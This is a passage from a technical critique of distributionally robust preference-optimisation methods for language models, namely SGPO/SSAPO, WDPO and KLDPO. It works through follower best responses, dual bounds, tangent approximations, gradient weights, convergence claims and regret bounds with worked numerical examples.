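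The follower concentrates on the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by the smallest margin. Some of these pairs are hard cases, and others are labelling errors, which are among the first that the follower shifts when the policy is confident.

The lowest sensible clip limit depends on β and on the length of the responses. With β = 0.1, a gap of −3 means that the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to the other, has fallen by 30 from its value under the reference policy. Chu and colleagues let their policy write up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and over 300 tokens a fall of 30 averages only 0.1 per token. A gap of −100 would require an average fall of more than 3 per token. A follower with no clip limit uses nearly all its budget on gaps that large.

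### Checking the answer with the dual formula

A second calculation confirms the answer without relying on the sorting argument. Give the follower's work a price λ per unit. For any λ ≥ 0, the worst expected loss is at most

λε + (1/N) Σ_i max over z ≥ a of [ℓ(z) − λ|z − ξ_i|].

Any allowed plan uses at most ε units of work, so adding λ ≥ 0 times the unused budget can't reduce its expected loss. Moving each pair to the destination that maximizes its loss minus λ times the work can't reduce the total either. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Duality is the stronger statement that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst expected loss.

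The inner maximum is easy to find. Between a and ξ_i the expression in brackets is convex in z, so its largest value is at one of the two ends, and above ξ_i it only falls. The bound becomes

D(λ) = λε + (1/N) Σ_i max{ℓ(ξ_i), ℓ(a) − λ(ξ_i − a)}.

A pair moves when its rise in loss per unit of work, r(ξ_i), exceeds the price. In the example, when λ is between 0.785 and 0.868 only the pair at −1 moves, using 0.5 units of work, and D has slope 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. Just below 0.785 the pair at 0 moves as well, total work jumps to 1.25, and the slope becomes −0.60. The minimum is at λ = 0.785, the price at which the follower is indifferent about moving the pair at 0. There

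D = 0.785 × 0.65 + ¼ × (1.478 + 0.693 + 0.313 + 0.127) = 1.163.

The sorting rule produced an allowed distribution with a mean loss of 1.163, and the dual formula shows that no allowed distribution has a higher mean loss, so both methods give the correct maximum.

The multiplier also measures how fast the worst mean loss grows with the radius. Raising ε from 0.65 to 0.66 raises that loss by about 0.0079. The rate is 0.868 for radii up to 0.5, 0.785 from there to 1.25, 0.684 to 2.25 and 0.584 to 3.5. At a radius of 3.5, all the mass is at −3 and the mean loss is 3.049, so a larger radius changes nothing.

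The same formula recovers the unclipped result. With no lower limit on z and λ < 1, moving a pair far enough down makes ℓ(z) − λ|z − ξ_i| arbitrarily large, so the bound is infinite. When λ ≥ 1, the maximum is at z = ξ_i, so no pair moves. The lowest bound is E_P̂[ℓ] + ε, at λ = 1.

### SSAPO's finite program

SSAPO, the algorithm built on SGPO, reaches the follower's response by a longer route. Chu and colleagues replace the curved loss with K straight lines, L_1 to L_K, each touching the curve from below. A convex curve lies above all its tangents, so the largest of the K lines at any gap,

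ℓ̃(ξ) = max over k of L_k(ξ),

never exceeds ℓ(ξ). Finding the worst distribution for ℓ̃ is then a problem with finitely many variables.

Each training pair i can split into K parts, one for each line. The variable s_ik is the share of pair i assigned to line k, and q_ik is that share times the distance it moves, counted here as positive when the gap goes down. Part k of pair i therefore ends up at ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik. The program is to maximise

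(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k s_ik · L_k(ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik)

subject to

- s_ik ≥ 0, and Σ_k s_ik = 1 for each pair i, so that all of its mass goes somewhere;
- (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k |q_ik| ≤ ε, so that the total work stays within the radius;
- a ≤ ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik ≤ b, so that every part stays inside a window.

In the NeurIPS version, the window is [a_t, b_t], where t is the training round. The lower end, a_t, acts as the clip limit. The upper end, b_t, does not affect the follower, because the follower has no reason to raise a gap.

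The purpose of q is to remove a product. If the variables were the share and the distance, the objective would multiply them together. If L_k has slope −m_k, however, then

s_ik · L_k(ξ_i − q_ik/s_ik) = s_ik · L_k(ξ_i) + m_k · q_ik,

which is linear in s and q. Multiplying the window constraint by s_ik makes that linear too. What remains is a linear program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle reliably even with very many variables. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn list the maximum of finitely many affine functions (straight lines, in one dimension) among the losses for which this happens.

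The program needs no constraint to make each part use the highest line at its destination, because using a lower line would reduce the objective. The window also forces q_ik to be zero when the share s_ik is zero. Without it, a part with no mass could have q_ik > 0, using up work and still adding m_k·q_ik to the objective. This is the limit of sending less and less mass further and further down, and it corresponds to no distribution.

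Chu and colleagues describe this step incorrectly in the first version. They quote the program as a theorem about concave losses, note that the DPO loss is convex, and then call the maximum of the tangent lines concave, although a maximum of straight lines is convex. The program is still valid because Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's result covers any maximum of finitely many concave functions, and each straight line is concave.

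### What more tangents change

Adding a tangent can only raise ℓ̃, and ℓ̃ stays below ℓ, so the program's value can only rise towards the true worst case. Chu and colleagues prove that the approximation tightens as K grows. If neighbouring tangents touch the curve a distance h apart, ℓ̃ is at most h²/32 below ℓ between them, because the second derivative of ℓ never exceeds ¼.

One way to choose the tangents is to take equally spaced probabilities p = k/K and convert each into the gap that produces it, t = log(p/(1 − p)). The tangent there is

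−log p − (1 − p)(ξ − t),

and for p = 1 it becomes the flat line at zero. In the four-point example, six such lines give a worst mean loss of 1.129 and twelve give 1.158, against the true 1.163. The twelve include the original six. Going from six lines to seven replaces nearly all of them, and ℓ̃ then falls at some gaps while rising at others.

In both cases, though, the distribution that solves the program is the one from the sorting rule, with 0.30 of the mass at −3 and 0.20 at 0. The proof of the rule used only that the loss is convex and decreasing, and the maximum of any set of tangents to ℓ is also convex and decreasing. The sorted response is therefore always among the program's solutions. Using too few tangents makes the program underestimate the damage and can also create ties. If the clip limit and a gap lie on the same straight piece, moving some mass all the way is no better than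 moving twice as much halfway, and the solver may return either solution.

More tangents can thus break ties, but they can't improve on the response that sorting gives. This matters when interpreting experiments that vary K.

### Tangents for probabilities, applied to gaps

The tangents that Chu and colleagues report using are different. For k = 1, …, K they are

L_k(x) = −(K/k)(x − k/K) − log(k/K).

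These are the tangents of −log x at x = k/K. According to the first version, the points are equally spaced between 0 and 1 because the sigmoid function σ takes values in that range. If x is the probability σ(ξ), −log x is the DPO loss and the lines are correct. But the algorithm as written builds P̂ from the gaps and applies the lines to them.

On gaps, the lines are far from tangent to the loss. Their slopes run from −K to −1, while the slope of ℓ always lies between −1 and 0. With K = 6:

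| Gap | DPO loss | Largest of the six reported lines |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 20.79 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 8.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −1 |

The approximation should lie below the loss everywhere, but at the gaps that matter most to the follower it is several times higher than the loss. Ties are a more serious problem. Below a gap of about 0.23, the largest line is the steepest one, with slope −6, so every unit of work done there adds exactly 6. In the example, any way of using the budget of 0.65 on the pairs at −1 and 0 is optimal, whether it moves a little mass to the clip limit or a lot of mass slightly. The sorted response is one of infinitely many solutions, and the solver determines which one is returned.

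If the solver instead receives σ(ξ), the lines work as intended, but the ball changes because distance is now a difference in probability. Gaps of 3 and 6 are only 0.045 apart, and a probability of zero, which corresponds to an infinitely negative gap, is just 0.5 away from a gap of 0. The true loss −log p has no upper limit as p approaches zero, so the follower could make it arbitrarily large with any positive radius.

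The number of tangents, K, limits the follower. At p = 0 the highest line has the value 1 + log K. For K = 6 this is 2.79, which is the loss at a gap of −2.73. On this reading, K acts as a hidden clip limit. As K increases, the follower gets stronger and never converges, because log K keeps growing.

The radius also has a different meaning when the follower shifts probabilities rather than gaps. In the four-point example with ε = 0.05 and K = 6, a follower that shifts gaps can raise the mean loss by at most 0.05. If it shifts probabilities instead, it can move 0.186 of the mass from σ(−1) = 0.27 to zero, which raises the approximated mean loss by 0.28.

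The formula doesn't show whether the solver's input is ξ or σ(ξ). Anyone reusing the code, which Chu and colleagues link in the repository EunTilofy/SSAPO, should check this there before interpreting ε or K. A program meant for gaps can keep the same values of k/K, provided it uses the converted tangents from the previous section.

### The cost of the solver

The sorting rule also removes most of the computation. SSAPO solves its program with sequential least squares programming, a general method for smooth nonlinear problems. For a group of 100 pairs with six tangents, it must find 600 shares and 600 movements. Chu and colleagues report processor times of 45 minutes for groups of 100 pairs, 206 minutes for groups of 200 and 630 minutes for groups of 300. Going from 100 to 200 pairs halves the number of groups, so the time per group rose about ninefold. Sorting the 30,000 gaps in their largest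 round takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer.

To keep the solver manageable, SSAPO divides the pairs into random groups, solves each group separately with the full radius ε and averages the resulting distributions. The average stays inside the original ball because the average work is still at most ε. But the follower can no longer shift work from one group to another. If the four-point example splits into {−1, 0} and {1, 2}, the follower has to use the second group's 0.65 on the pair at 1, where each unit of work adds only 0.684. The mean loss is then 1.116 instead of 1.163. Random groups of 100 resemble the whole dataset much more closely than these groups of two do, so they should reduce the mean loss by less. Sorting all the gaps at once avoids this reduction entirely.

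## Updating the policy against the best response

Sorting the gaps gives the follower's best response to the current policy. The leader then updates the policy's parameters θ to reduce the worst-case mean loss. In ordinary DPO, the loss on pair i falls at the rate σ(−ξ_i) as its gap ξ_i grows. A training step therefore weights each gradient ∇ξ_i by σ(−ξ_i) and moves θ in the direction of their sum. Robust training uses the same form of update but changes the weights.

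### The leader's gradient

If the leader treats the follower's best response as a fixed list of numerical gaps, the list's mean loss is the same for any policy. Its gradient with respect to θ is then zero, so the leader can't use it to update the policy. The correct gradient has to include how the follower's options change when the policy changes.

In the dual formula, each pair contributes max{ℓ(ξ_i), ℓ(a) − λ(ξ_i − a)}, where λ is the loss the follower can add per extra unit of work. If the pair stays put, this term has slope −σ(−ξ_i) in ξ_i, as in DPO. If the follower moves the pair to the clip limit a, the slope is −λ. The moved pair's loss is ℓ(a) wherever it started, but a higher starting gap makes the move longer, and the follower has to take the extra work from elsewhere, where each unit was adding λ to the loss.

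Let m_i be the share of pair i that the follower moves. With a held fixed, the gradient of the worst mean loss F is

∇F = −(1/N) Σ_i [(1 − m_i) · σ(−ξ_i) + m_i · λ] ∇ξ_i,

where ∇ξ_i = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]. The square bracket is the new pull.

In the four-point example, with a clip limit of −3 and a radius of 0.65, λ is 0.785, and the follower moves all of the pair at −1 and a fifth of the pair at 0. The pull on the pair at −1 rises from 0.731 to 0.785. The pull on the pair at 0 rises from 0.500 to 0.8 × 0.500 + 0.2 × 0.785 = 0.557, and the other two pulls do not change. As a check, raising the lowest gap from −1 to −0.9 and solving the follower's problem again lowers the worst mean loss from 1.1633 to 1.1436, a fall of 0.0196, which equals ¼ × 0.785 × 0.1.

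Another incorrect shortcut is to keep each pair's movement fixed and differentiate the loss at its destination. That gives the pair at −1 a pull of σ(3) = 0.953, which is too high because it assumes that a pair starting at −0.9 would stop at −2.9, when the follower would move it to −3.

The clip limit also has to stay fixed while the leader moves. If the limit were always 2 below the lowest gap, raising that gap would raise the limit too, and the pull on the pair at −1 would be 0.986. The leader would then be rewarded for restricting the follower. Chu and colleagues recompute their window each round, which is harmless as long as the policy update treats the window as a constant.

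The pulls depend on the radius in a less obvious way:

| Gap | ε = 0 (DPO) | ε = 0.65 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.684 | 0.584 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.584 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.398 | 0 |

When the radius is small, the leader's gradient gives more weight to the pairs the policy ranks worst. As the radius grows, the follower moves more pairs all the way, and each of these pairs has the same weight, λ. At a radius of 4, the follower can move every pair to −3 whatever the policy does, so the leader's gradient is zero.

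Because the pull is equal, a clip limit can also slightly protect the policy from its very worst pairs. DPO gives a pair with a gap of −2.5 a pull of 0.924, while the robust update with λ = 0.785 gives it a pull of 0.785. Among fully moved pairs, only those with gaps above about −1.30 get a stronger pull than under DPO.

The leader minimises F, which is the minimum of the dual bound D(λ) over λ, so one optimiser can minimise D over θ and λ together without a separate solver. For a given λ, D is an average of losses on single pairs plus a constant, which suits ordinary training in small batches. Alternatively, a trainer can compute all the gaps, sort them to find λ, and hold λ fixed for a few hundred steps, though it will then be slightly out of date.

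### What happens to wrong labels

A mislabelled pair can have the same gap as a correctly labelled pair that the policy ranks wrongly, and the follower then treats them alike. If the pair at −1 has a wrong label, robust training increases the pull towards the error from 0.731 to 0.785. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Chu and colleagues that robust reweighting stops noisy self-labels from derailing training. The extra pull makes sense if the label reflects a real group of users who may be more common later, but it does harm if somebody clicked the wrong button.

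Kullback–Leibler training goes much further in the same direction. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, develop a version called KLDPO, which weights each pair in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ). A smaller temperature τ makes the weights more unequal. Reversing the sign, so that weights are proportional to e^(−ℓ/τ), trusts high-loss pairs less. With τ = 1 and weights that average one, the pulls in the four-point example are:

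| Gap | DPO | Wasserstein, ε = 0.65 | Weights e^ℓ | Weights e^(−ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

In the last column, the weight is proportional to σ(ξ), the policy's probability that the label is right. DPO's gradient also scales each pair by σ(−ξ), so pairs with ξ near zero have the most influence and pairs where the policy confidently disagrees with the annotator have very little.

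*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) addresses noisy pairs with Dr. DPO, which adds one line of code to DPO. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe Dr. DPO's extra setting as a tunable reliability parameter. Xu and colleagues distinguish their own work, which targets a change in whose preferences count, from Dr. DPO, which targets corrupted data. "Robust" describes both aims, although they can require opposite weights on the same pair.

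Down-weighting high-loss pairs also discounts hard cases and minority tastes, and it makes the policy's early mistakes persist. The loss alone doesn't show whether a pair is mislabeled or reflects a disagreement, so someone has to relabel a sample of the high-loss pairs to find out which is more common.

### SSAPO's loop

SSAPO combines the follower with self-annotation. As Chu and colleagues print it, the algorithm runs as follows:

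1. Train the policy on the 2,000 human-labelled seed pairs.
2. Take new prompts, let the policy write responses to them, and let it rank those responses to make new preference pairs.
3. Compute the reward gaps, divide the pairs into random groups, and solve the follower's program in each group.
4. Give pair i the weight w_i = Σ_k s_ik, and train the policy on the weighted DPO loss Σ_i w_i ℓ(ξ_i).

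Steps 2 to 4 repeat for three rounds.

The weight in step 4 is always 1 because the follower's program requires the shares s_ik of each pair to add up to 1. In the four-point example, the pair at 0 splits into a share of 0.2 that moves to −3 and a share of 0.8 that stays, so it gets the same weight as a pair that doesn't move. The weight doesn't include the movements q_ik, which describe what the follower has done.

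The printed update is therefore ordinary DPO on self-annotated pairs. The radius, the number of tangents, the clip limit and the division into groups do not affect it, so the hours of solver time that Chu and colleagues report do not improve it. If their code follows the printed algorithm, any improvement over plain DPO on the seed pairs comes from self-annotation.

The code may compute something other than the printed update. Logging the weights would settle this, since any spread beyond the solver's rounding error means that the code and the printed algorithm differ. Two runs with the same random seed, one at radius zero and one at a large radius, would also settle it, because the printed update should produce the same policy in both, up to numerical error.

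To fix this, step 4 should weight each pair by its robust pull divided by its DPO pull, and treat that ratio as a constant when differentiating. In the four-point example the weights are 1.07, 1.11, 1 and 1. They stay close to 1 even though the radius of 0.65 is large enough to nearly double the worst mean loss. A correct implementation could well produce a policy that is hard to distinguish from a DPO policy.

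Grouping would begin to matter after this repair, because each group has its own λ. Splitting the four points into {−1, 0} and {1, 2}, as before, changes three of the pulls:

| Gap | Pull, all pairs together | Pull, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.785 | 0.820 |
| 0 | 0.557 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.404 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

Self-annotation also changes which errors the follower can find. If the policy ranks responses by its own implied reward, every new pair starts with a gap of zero or more, including the pairs it labelled wrongly. The follower begins with the near-ties, where the policy is most likely to be wrong, and the corrected update pushes the policy harder towards the labels it was least confident in. Confident mistakes have large gaps, so the follower reaches them last and does little about them, although they are the errors that self-annotation is most likely to compound.

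### The convergence theorem

Both versions of SGPO have a theorem that alternating updates converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by some factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.5, ten rounds would cut the distance about a thousandfold.

In the first version, Chu and colleagues re-centre the ball every round on the follower's previous distribution P_t. The follower can then move up to ε further each round, so it can drift away from the data. In the four-point example with the policy held fixed, the follower needs 3.5 units of work to move everything to −3, so at 0.65 per round it gets there in six rounds.

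For the same reason, the procedure generally cannot converge to the intended limit. Suppose it settles at a policy π* and a distribution P*. Then P* must be the worst distribution for π* within ε of P* itself. If any other distribution Q were worse for π*, however far away, the follower could mix a little of Q into P*, stay inside the ball and make π* perform worse. So P* must be the worst of all distributions for π*, regardless of the training data. The equilibrium guaranteed by the theorem lies within ε of the training data, so the procedure's limit can match it only if the ball around the training data includes that worst distribution.

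The NeurIPS version centres the ball on the current policy's gaps, which stops the drift, but its leader step has a different fault. The leader maximises the expected value of log σ(ξ) under the follower's distribution, less a penalty for moving away from the current policy. By then the follower's distribution is a fixed distribution over numbers, so the expected value is the same for every policy. Only the penalty depends on the leader's choice, and it is smallest when the policy doesn't move, so training would never change the policy.

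This also contradicts the theorem. In trying to show that one round brings any two starting points closer together, Chu and colleagues leave out the new policy's dependence on the previous one. But the printed step leaves the policy unchanged, so two runs that start from different policies never get closer.

A sound theorem requires the score to depend on the policy, but that alone is not sufficient. In the earlier game with score xy and moves between −1 and 1, the leader's best first move is 0. If the players instead take turns giving their best replies, starting from y = 1, the leader plays 1, the follower −1, the leader −1 and the follower 1, and the cycle repeats forever. If the leader takes small steps and the follower gives a new best reply after each one, the leader's move stays near 0 and approaches it if the steps shrink. This is gradient descent on the worst-case loss, and its convergence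 depends on the shape of that loss.

With a Wasserstein ball on reward gaps, the worst mean loss F can fail to be convex in the policy's parameters, even when the gaps are linear in those parameters. Suppose the lowest two gaps in the four-point example move from (−1.4, 0.2) to (−0.6, −0.2). The worst mean losses at the two ends average 1.1625, but the worst mean loss at the midpoint, (−1, 0), is 1.1633. A convex function's value at the midpoint is never above the average of its values at the ends, so F is not convex.

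The problem is better behaved when the ball is placed on the data themselves, because the ball then does not move with the policy. For each distribution in such a ball, the expected DPO loss of a log-linear policy is convex, so the worst-case loss, which is the maximum of these convex functions, is convex too. Xu and colleagues prove that their Wasserstein loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They assume a log-linear policy with bounded parameters, and response features that vary in every direction under every distribution in the ball. If the follower's response is also exact, the dataset is fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably, the policy updates can be shown to converge.

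The convergence rate would usually be slower than the one Chu and colleagues state. The worst-case loss has kinks where the follower switches from one target to another. For such losses, the standard guarantee is that the distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many steps. A linear rate would also require a smooth loss. SSAPO would still fall outside the theorem because it trains a neural network and adds new pairs, labelled by the changing policy, in each of its three rounds.

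### Replacing the follower with a penalty

Xu and colleagues avoid alternating updates. They point out that a trainer cannot directly control the data distribution and has no samples from the other distributions in the ball, and they consider standard alternating-gradient methods unstable and impractical for large language models. Their Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the data to estimate how much the follower can increase the loss.

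They use the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which limits the root mean square of the distances moved. Suppose the follower moves each training point z_i by a small vector d_i. The mean loss changes by roughly the average of ∇_z ℓ(z_i) · d_i, and the budget requires the average of ‖d_i‖² to be at most ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most damage comes from making each d_i proportional to the gradient at that point. The robust loss is then approximately

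(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(z_i) + ρ · √[(1/n) Σ_i ‖∇_z ℓ(z_i)‖²].

The policy trains on this sum with ordinary gradient descent. The second term penalises the policy's sensitivity to its input, most strongly where the loss is steep.

In the example with cited sources, the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to ψ is θσ(−θψ). At DPO's solution this is 0.2θ for the 80% of pairs with ψ = +1 and 0.8θ for the rest, so the root mean square is 0.4θ. With ρ = 0.1, minimising the penalised loss gives a fitted probability of 0.76. The W1 ball, which restricts extreme moves less, gave 0.70 at the same numerical radius.

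The approximation is proven only for small balls. It comes from a theorem that Gao and colleagues published in 2022, in which the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, and the error is of order 1/n. With 10,000 pairs, 1/√n is 0.01. A radius of that order allows for random variation in which pairs were sampled. A move to a new population of users may be a much larger shift, and it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the theorem gives no error bound for a radius chosen to cover it.

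Text adds a further complication because prompts are discrete. The gradient ∇_z is defined only for a continuous representation, such as embeddings, and distance between embeddings is hard to measure.

The penalty also takes a lot of computation and memory. It contains a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to θ means backpropagating through a backward pass and storing the intermediate results. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with WDPO, but at 8 billion they report only KLDPO, for computational reasons. KLDPO's weights come from losses that the forward pass has already computed.

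Small batches also weaken the penalty. It uses the square root of an average over the whole dataset, and taking the square root within each batch and then averaging gives a lower value. With one pair per batch, the penalty in the example drops from 0.4θ to 0.8 × 0.2θ + 0.2 × 0.8θ = 0.32θ, so the same ρ gives a fifth less robustness.

It was also unclear how much data WDPO needs. Xu and colleagues bound the error in the fitted parameters by a multiple of n^(−1/4), the same rate as in *TPO* and slower than the n^(−1/2) of ordinary DPO. They suspected that the slower rate was due to the difficulty of the analysis, and left open whether it could be improved. Sahu and Wells have since proved the n^(−1/2) rate for both WDPO and KLDPO, so under their assumptions robustness need not slow the rate at which the error shrinks with more data.

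Using the squared distance while keeping the ball on reward gaps would solve SGPO's existence problem. Sending a little mass a very long way would no longer benefit the follower, so it would have a best response without any clip limit. But the slope of the loss in the gap ξ is −σ(−ξ), so for a small radius ρ the penalty becomes ρ times the root mean square of σ(−ξ). The mean of σ(−ξ)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Like the DPO loss, it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the penalty would leave the fitted probability at 0.80 in the example with cited sources.

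## Proving the regret bound and reading it correctly

The regret bound applies to the policy that solves the leader's problem, however it is found, so the faults in SSAPO's update don't affect the bound. Chu and colleagues state that this policy's regret is at most 2Lε everywhere in a ball of radius ε around the training data, where L limits how fast any allowed policy's score can change as the data change. For a ball on response pairs, the bound is correct, but the published proof contains an error, and ordinary DPO satisfies the same bound.

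### A proof from worst-case values

Let S(π, P) be the expected score of policy π on distribution P, which is the mean of log σ(ξ), and let V(π) be its worst-case value, the lowest score it gets in the ball. The robust policy π* maximises V. Let π_P be the best allowed policy on P. The Lipschitz assumption is that, for every allowed policy and any two distributions,

|S(π, P) − S(π, Q)| ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

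L_R is the limit on how fast the implied reward changes with the response. L equals L_R if the distance between two pairs is the sum of how far each response moves. With Euclidean distance, which Chu and colleagues call the typical choice, L is √2 times L_R.

The published proof applies this inequality twice, once to each policy, and gets

S(π_P, P) − S(π*, P) ≤ [S(π_P, P̂) − S(π*, P̂)] + 2Lε.

It then drops the bracket, arguing that π* is the minimax solution and so can't score below π_P on the training data. But π* has the best worst-case value, while the DPO policy has the best training score. In the example with cited sources, the policy trained against transport has a mean training loss of 0.526, compared with 0.500 for DPO. If P is the training distribution, π_P is the DPO policy and the bracket is +0.026.

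Bounding the bracket instead of dropping it gives a weaker result. The robust policy's training score is at least V(π*), which is at least the DPO policy's worst-case value, which is at least the DPO policy's training score minus Lε. The bracket is therefore at most Lε, and the total bound is 3Lε.

Comparing worst-case values directly recovers the constant 2. For any P in the ball,

S(π*, P) ≥ V(π*) ≥ V(π_P) ≥ S(π_P, P) − 2Lε.

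The first step holds because P is in the ball, and the second because π* maximises V. The third holds because P and any other distribution Q in the ball are each within ε of P̂, and so within 2ε of each other. Moving from P to Q therefore lowers the score of π_P by at most 2Lε. Rearranging gives the regret bound. V can be a limit that no distribution reaches, so the proof also holds when the follower has no exact best response.

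No smaller constant works under these assumptions. Suppose the data points are numbers, all the training data sit at 0, and only two policies are allowed, one scoring Lz at the point z and the other −Lz. Both have a worst-case value of −Lε. Whichever policy the leader picks, moving all the data by ε in the direction that lowers that policy's score gives a regret of 2Lε.

### The same bound for DPO

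The DPO policy has the highest score on P̂. If P is at distance δ from P̂, then

S(π_DPO, P) ≥ S(π_DPO, P̂) − Lδ ≥ S(π_P, P̂) − Lδ ≥ S(π_P, P) − 2Lδ.

DPO's regret is therefore at most 2Lδ, which is at most 2Lε inside the ball. Near the training data, DPO has the better guarantee. Keeping track of δ in the robust policy's proof gives a bound of L(ε + δ), which is still Lε when the data don't shift, whereas DPO has no regret in that case.

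When P is outside the ball, each policy's regret is at most 2Lδ. For the robust policy, the mixture of P̂ and P that gives P weight ε/δ is in the ball and at most δ − ε from P, so the policy's score on P is at least V(π*) − L(δ − ε). Since V(π*) ≥ V(π_P) ≥ S(π_P, P) − L(ε + δ), its regret is at most L(δ − ε) + L(ε + δ) = 2Lδ.

But using one L for every policy hides a difference between the robust policy's bound and DPO's. The robust policy's proof uses L only in its last step, which concerns π_P. If L_P is the Lipschitz constant of π_P alone, the robust policy's regret is at most 2L_P·ε, however sensitive the robust policy itself is. DPO's bound becomes (L_DPO + L_P)δ, which grows with DPO's sensitivity.

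The proof for the robust policy holds for any comparison policy, including the reference policy. The reference policy has a gap of zero on every pair, so its loss is always log 2, or about 0.693. If the leader can choose the reference policy, the robust policy's loss can't exceed log 2 anywhere in the ball. Losses are never negative, so its regret can't exceed log 2 either.

DPO has no such ceiling. In the example with cited sources, a follower with a budget of 1 can move very few pairs very far down, pushing DPO's loss towards 1.89 and its regret towards 1.19. Robust training with a radius of 1 sets θ to zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 on every distribution, but its training loss is 0.19 higher than DPO's.

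The bound 2Lε is useful only when it is below the ceiling of 0.693 that comparison with the reference policy already gives, so Lε must be below about 0.35. At a radius of 0.1, this requires L to be below about 3.5, and L may be far larger than that for a language model.

### The claimed lower bound for DPO

Chu and colleagues also claim that DPO does much worse than the robust policy under large shifts. If P* is at distance δ from the training data, their first version gives

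Regret(π_DPO, P*) ≥ L(δ − 2ε).

This inequality can't hold for every shift. DPO training doesn't use a radius, so the left side doesn't depend on ε. If the inequality held for every ε, we could let ε go to zero, and DPO's regret would be at least Lδ even under a harmless shift of size δ.

Harmless shifts are easy to construct. Suppose that in the example with cited sources, both responses in every pair gain one source. The difference ψ between them stays the same, so every policy's score stays the same, the DPO policy is still the best one, and its regret is zero. Yet each pair has moved a total distance of 2, and no transport plan has a smaller average distance, because the average number of sources per pair has to rise by 2. With ε = 0.1, the claimed lower bound on regret is 1.8L. L must be at least 1.39, the sensitivity of the DPO policy, so the theorem implies that DPO's regret is at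 least 2.5.

The claim also fails for a shift that changes scores. If half of the pairs of each kind become comparisons between responses with equal numbers of sources, the shift is 0.5. The new pairs have ψ = 0 and a loss of 0.693 under any θ, so they don't affect which θ is best, and DPO's regret is again zero. The policy trained against transport with a radius of 0.1 has a regret of 0.013.

Chu and colleagues begin the proof with a valid lower bound on DPO's regret, which is the training score of the best policy on P*, minus DPO's training score, minus 2Lδ. The difference between the two training scores is zero or negative because DPO has the best training score. They drop the difference for that reason, but removing a negative term from a lower bound is not valid. The resulting claim that DPO's regret is at least −2Lδ is true only because regret is never negative, so it is uninformative.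 They then cite the upper bound of 2Lε on the robust policy's regret, note that it is below Lδ when δ > 2ε, and conclude that the two regrets differ by at least L(δ − 2ε). This requires DPO's regret to be at least Lδ, which no earlier step establishes.

The upper bound doesn't apply at this point either. It covers distributions within ε of the training data, and P* is more than 2ε away. Chu and colleagues nonetheless divide the lower bound by it to obtain an advantage ratio:

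Regret(π_DPO, P*) / Regret(π*, P*) ≥ (δ − 2ε)/(2ε).

Neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction is supported. For a shift of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the ratio should be at least 1.5, but it is zero because DPO has no regret and the robust policy has some.

A weaker reading, that some shifts make DPO's regret grow linearly, is true. Suppose the follower in the example with cited sources now has a budget δ of 0.3 or more and moves very few pairs very far down. The best reply is then close to θ = 0, and DPO's regret approaches 1.39δ − 0.19. The policy trained against transport with a radius of 0.1 has θ = 0.85, and its regret approaches 0.85δ − 0.17. Robust training therefore helps against this kind of shift, but its regret also grows linearly. At δ = 1 the regrets are 1.19 and 0.68, a ratio of 1.75, while the corollary's lower bound on the ratio is 4. As δ increases, the actual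 ratio approaches 1.64, but the lower bound grows without limit.

### Zero regret on reward gaps

When the Wasserstein ball is defined over reward gaps, each Q is a distribution over numbers, and its mean score is the same for every policy. The leader step as printed in the NeurIPS version therefore never changes the policy.

All policies then tie on every Q, so regret is always zero. Since the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in the gap, the upper bound becomes 2ε, which is true but trivial. The lower bound for DPO becomes δ − 2ε, which is positive whenever δ exceeds 2ε and so contradicts the definition of regret.

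The most charitable repair is to keep P as a distribution over preference pairs and compute the gaps separately for each policy, so that policies can score differently on the same P. If we say a shift has size at most ε only when it moves every allowed policy's gap distribution by at most ε, then comparing worst-case values gives a regret bound of 2ε.

But this brings back the constant L, which the gap ball was meant to remove. Moving the texts by a distance d can move a policy's gaps by up to L·d, so the radius must be at least L·d to cover such a move. In the example with cited sources, if θ can be as high as 1.73, a shift of 0.1 in ψ can move the gap distribution by 0.173, which a gap radius of 0.1 doesn't cover. Without a clip limit, robust training on gaps returns the DPO policy, so the repaired theorem is a guarantee for DPO.

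In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Chu and colleagues still claim regret of order ε within the ball, but they omit the contrast with linear growth for DPO that appeared in the first version's abstract.

### Regret and worst-case value in the example

A valid bound can be too loose to show which policy has less regret. The example with cited sources is simple enough to compute regret exactly. In 80% of the training pairs, the annotator chose the response with one more source. Suppose that share can be anything from 75% to 85% in later data, the range a reweighting adversary can reach with a radius of 0.1.

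If the share is q, the best policy has a fitted probability of q. A policy with fitted probability p then has regret

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

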